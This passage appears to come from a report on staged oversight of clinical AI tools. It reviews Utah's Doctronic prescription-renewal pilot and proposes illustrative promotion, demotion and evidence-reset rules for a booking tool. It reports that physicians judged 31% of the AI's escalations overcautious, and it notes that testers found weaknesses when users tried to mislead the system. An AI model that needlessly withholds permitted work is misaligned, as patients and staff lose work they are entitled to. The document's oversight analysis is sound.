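Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported on Nolla's stages in October. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reported that the one-year pilot covers only topical treatments. If there were no errors, the first 100 patients would support an error rate below 3%, and all 500 would support a rate below 0.6%. These limits may be acceptable for a cream that causes mild irritation. But Nolla's AI also has to decide whether the patient has acne, whereas a renewal starts from a clinician's earlier decision.

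The Doctronic figures come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite the word "Draft" in its title. The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter refusing the medical board's request to suspend the pilot, officials wrote that Doctronic must show consistent safety in one phase before starting the next. Without pass marks, it is hard for outsiders to judge whether Doctronic has met that requirement.

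Accounts of the phases also differ. The agreement counts patients, but Nonalgorithmic says physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines. Counting by group is much stricter, because the list has about 190 drugs and 250 patients would provide little more than one case per drug on average. The list includes cetirizine, a common allergy tablet, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. Many safe renewals of cetirizine would provide almost no evidence about the safety of renewing flecainide.

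The first five months of results come from Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two supported renewal in 97% of cases.

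The method behind the 97% figure favors the AI. A second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had doubts, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second physician might also have questioned some of the renewals that the first approved. The physicians also judged whether each renewal was appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered, so a reviewer could agree with an unsafe renewal if the AI never learned about an abnormal blood test.

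The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of these escalations overcautious. The state office welcomed this caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, the 91% agreement rate will no longer apply, because the tuned system will approve cases that the tested version would have escalated.

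About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic itself had used a published risk scale to analyse the cases in which its AI and physicians disagreed, and reported none above "minor-to-moderate risk". A physician still had to authorise every prescription at that point, so the lack of incidents was evidence about the AI and the physicians together. Outside testers had also found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system.

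Later data are less reassuring. Nonalgorithmic reports that 13 of the renewals reviewed up to September 2026 raised safety concerns, and that two physicians disagreed with the AI on each of them. It doesn't give the total number reviewed. The AI completed fewer than 600 requests, so if reviewers looked at all of them, the rate would be over 2%. The state has begun its own review with ten volunteer clinicians. Until the state reports its findings, the results support keeping physician approval more than removing it.

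### A sample promotion rule

The numbers in this rule are illustrative. The rule covers a tool that books routine diabetes follow-ups at a clinic with 200 requests a week. A serious error is booking the wrong patient, changing another visit or reporting a booking that doesn't exist. A minor error is one that staff can correct with a phone call, such as a slot of the wrong length.

| Stage | Required to move on |
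|---|---|
| Past cases | 300 cases, including 60 in which the tool should not book; no serious errors |
| Silent trial | 800 live requests over at least four weeks; no serious errors and no more than 16 minor ones |
| Supervised group | 1,000 bookings that staff approve one by one; no serious errors and no more than 20 minor ones; staff catch at least 80% of planted errors |
| Standing rule, first 500 bookings | Staff check every booking the same day; no serious errors; no more than 50 bookings a day |
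| Standing rule, afterwards | Staff check a random 50 bookings a week and every complaint |

An error counts against the tool even if staff correct it before approving the booking. Otherwise, careful staff could promote a careless tool.

The two live stages before the standing rule contain 1,800 cases. If reviewers find 80% of serious errors in both stages, a clean record supports a serious error rate below about 0.2%, or one in 480. A tool with a true rate of one in 1,000 would probably fail, since it would make at least one serious error in 1,800 cases about five times out of six. A clinic might accept a looser rule for bookings, but drug orders would justify this rule or a stricter one.

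The limit of 16 minor errors in 800 is 2%, but a tool that meets it could plausibly have a true rate of 3%. The clinic should decide whether its receptionists could handle the extra calls at that rate.

A tool that passes is eligible for promotion, but its named owner still has to confirm that tier 4 would save enough work to justify the risk and that the law allows it.

### A sample demotion rule

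These numbers are illustrative too. Demotion should be faster than promotion, because a faulty tool can keep making errors while people discuss it.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| One serious error | Cut off write access at once and check every booking since the last clean review; after a fix, restart at the supervised stage with the count at zero |
| Four or more minor errors in the weekly sample of 50 | Staff approve each booking until 200 in a row contain no more than four minor errors |
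| Reviewers catch fewer than 80% of planted errors | A second person rechecks the last four weekly samples, and the clinic postpones any expansion |
| The share of requests passed to staff falls by half | Staff approve each booking until someone has found the reason |

One serious error is enough reason to stop the tool because the same cause may have affected other patients, even though a single error doesn't prove that the tool's error rate is above the limit.

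The second trigger allows for chance. If the true rate of minor errors is 2%, a weekly sample of 50 bookings will contain four or more minor errors in about two weeks out of 100. If the rate rises to 10%, that will happen in about three weeks out of four. A clinic that wants a quicker warning can check more bookings or lower the trigger, but it will have more false alarms.

The last trigger, a sudden fall in the number of difficult requests staff receive, can mean that one of the tool's checks has stopped working and the tool is now booking visits it used to question, even though fewer difficult requests may look like an improvement.

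### What should reset the evidence

Evidence that a tool has worked without problems comes from a particular version, setting and task. When any of these changes, the hospital has to decide how much of that evidence still applies.

| Change | What the old evidence no longer covers | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version or new instructions | How the tool makes its choices | Past cases, a silent trial and the supervised stage, with every count back at zero |
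| A new clinic | That clinic's patients, visit types and ways of writing requests | A silent trial and the supervised stage in the new clinic only |
| A new drug on the permitted list | That drug's doses, blood tests and interactions | All the stages for that drug, plus interaction and duplicate checks for the others |
| A change to the EHR or its data | Whether the tool receives the right information | Past cases with freshly extracted data, then a short silent trial |

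Stanford already does part of this. Shah and colleagues rerun an automation's test set whenever its model is updated or withdrawn. They also occasionally re-extract some test patients' data, which can reveal that the EHR now supplies different data even when the model hasn't changed.

The list of drugs an AI tool may renew tends to grow. Doctronic left out all injectable drugs at first, but its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add some once the system has proved safe. Tablet renewals would be poor evidence for that step, since injections raise new questions, such as whether the patient is using the device correctly. In TechTarget, the Stanford researcher Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it faced at the start. A hospital can guard against this by keeping the list of permitted drugs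 in its own gateway rather than in the vendor's software.

The hospital can't always choose when a change happens, because a vendor may withdraw an old model at short notice or need to install a security fix the same day. The hospital can then accept the update and move the tool down to tier 3 until the new version has passed. Staff will have more bookings to approve for a few weeks, so the clinic needs enough people who can still do the work by hand.
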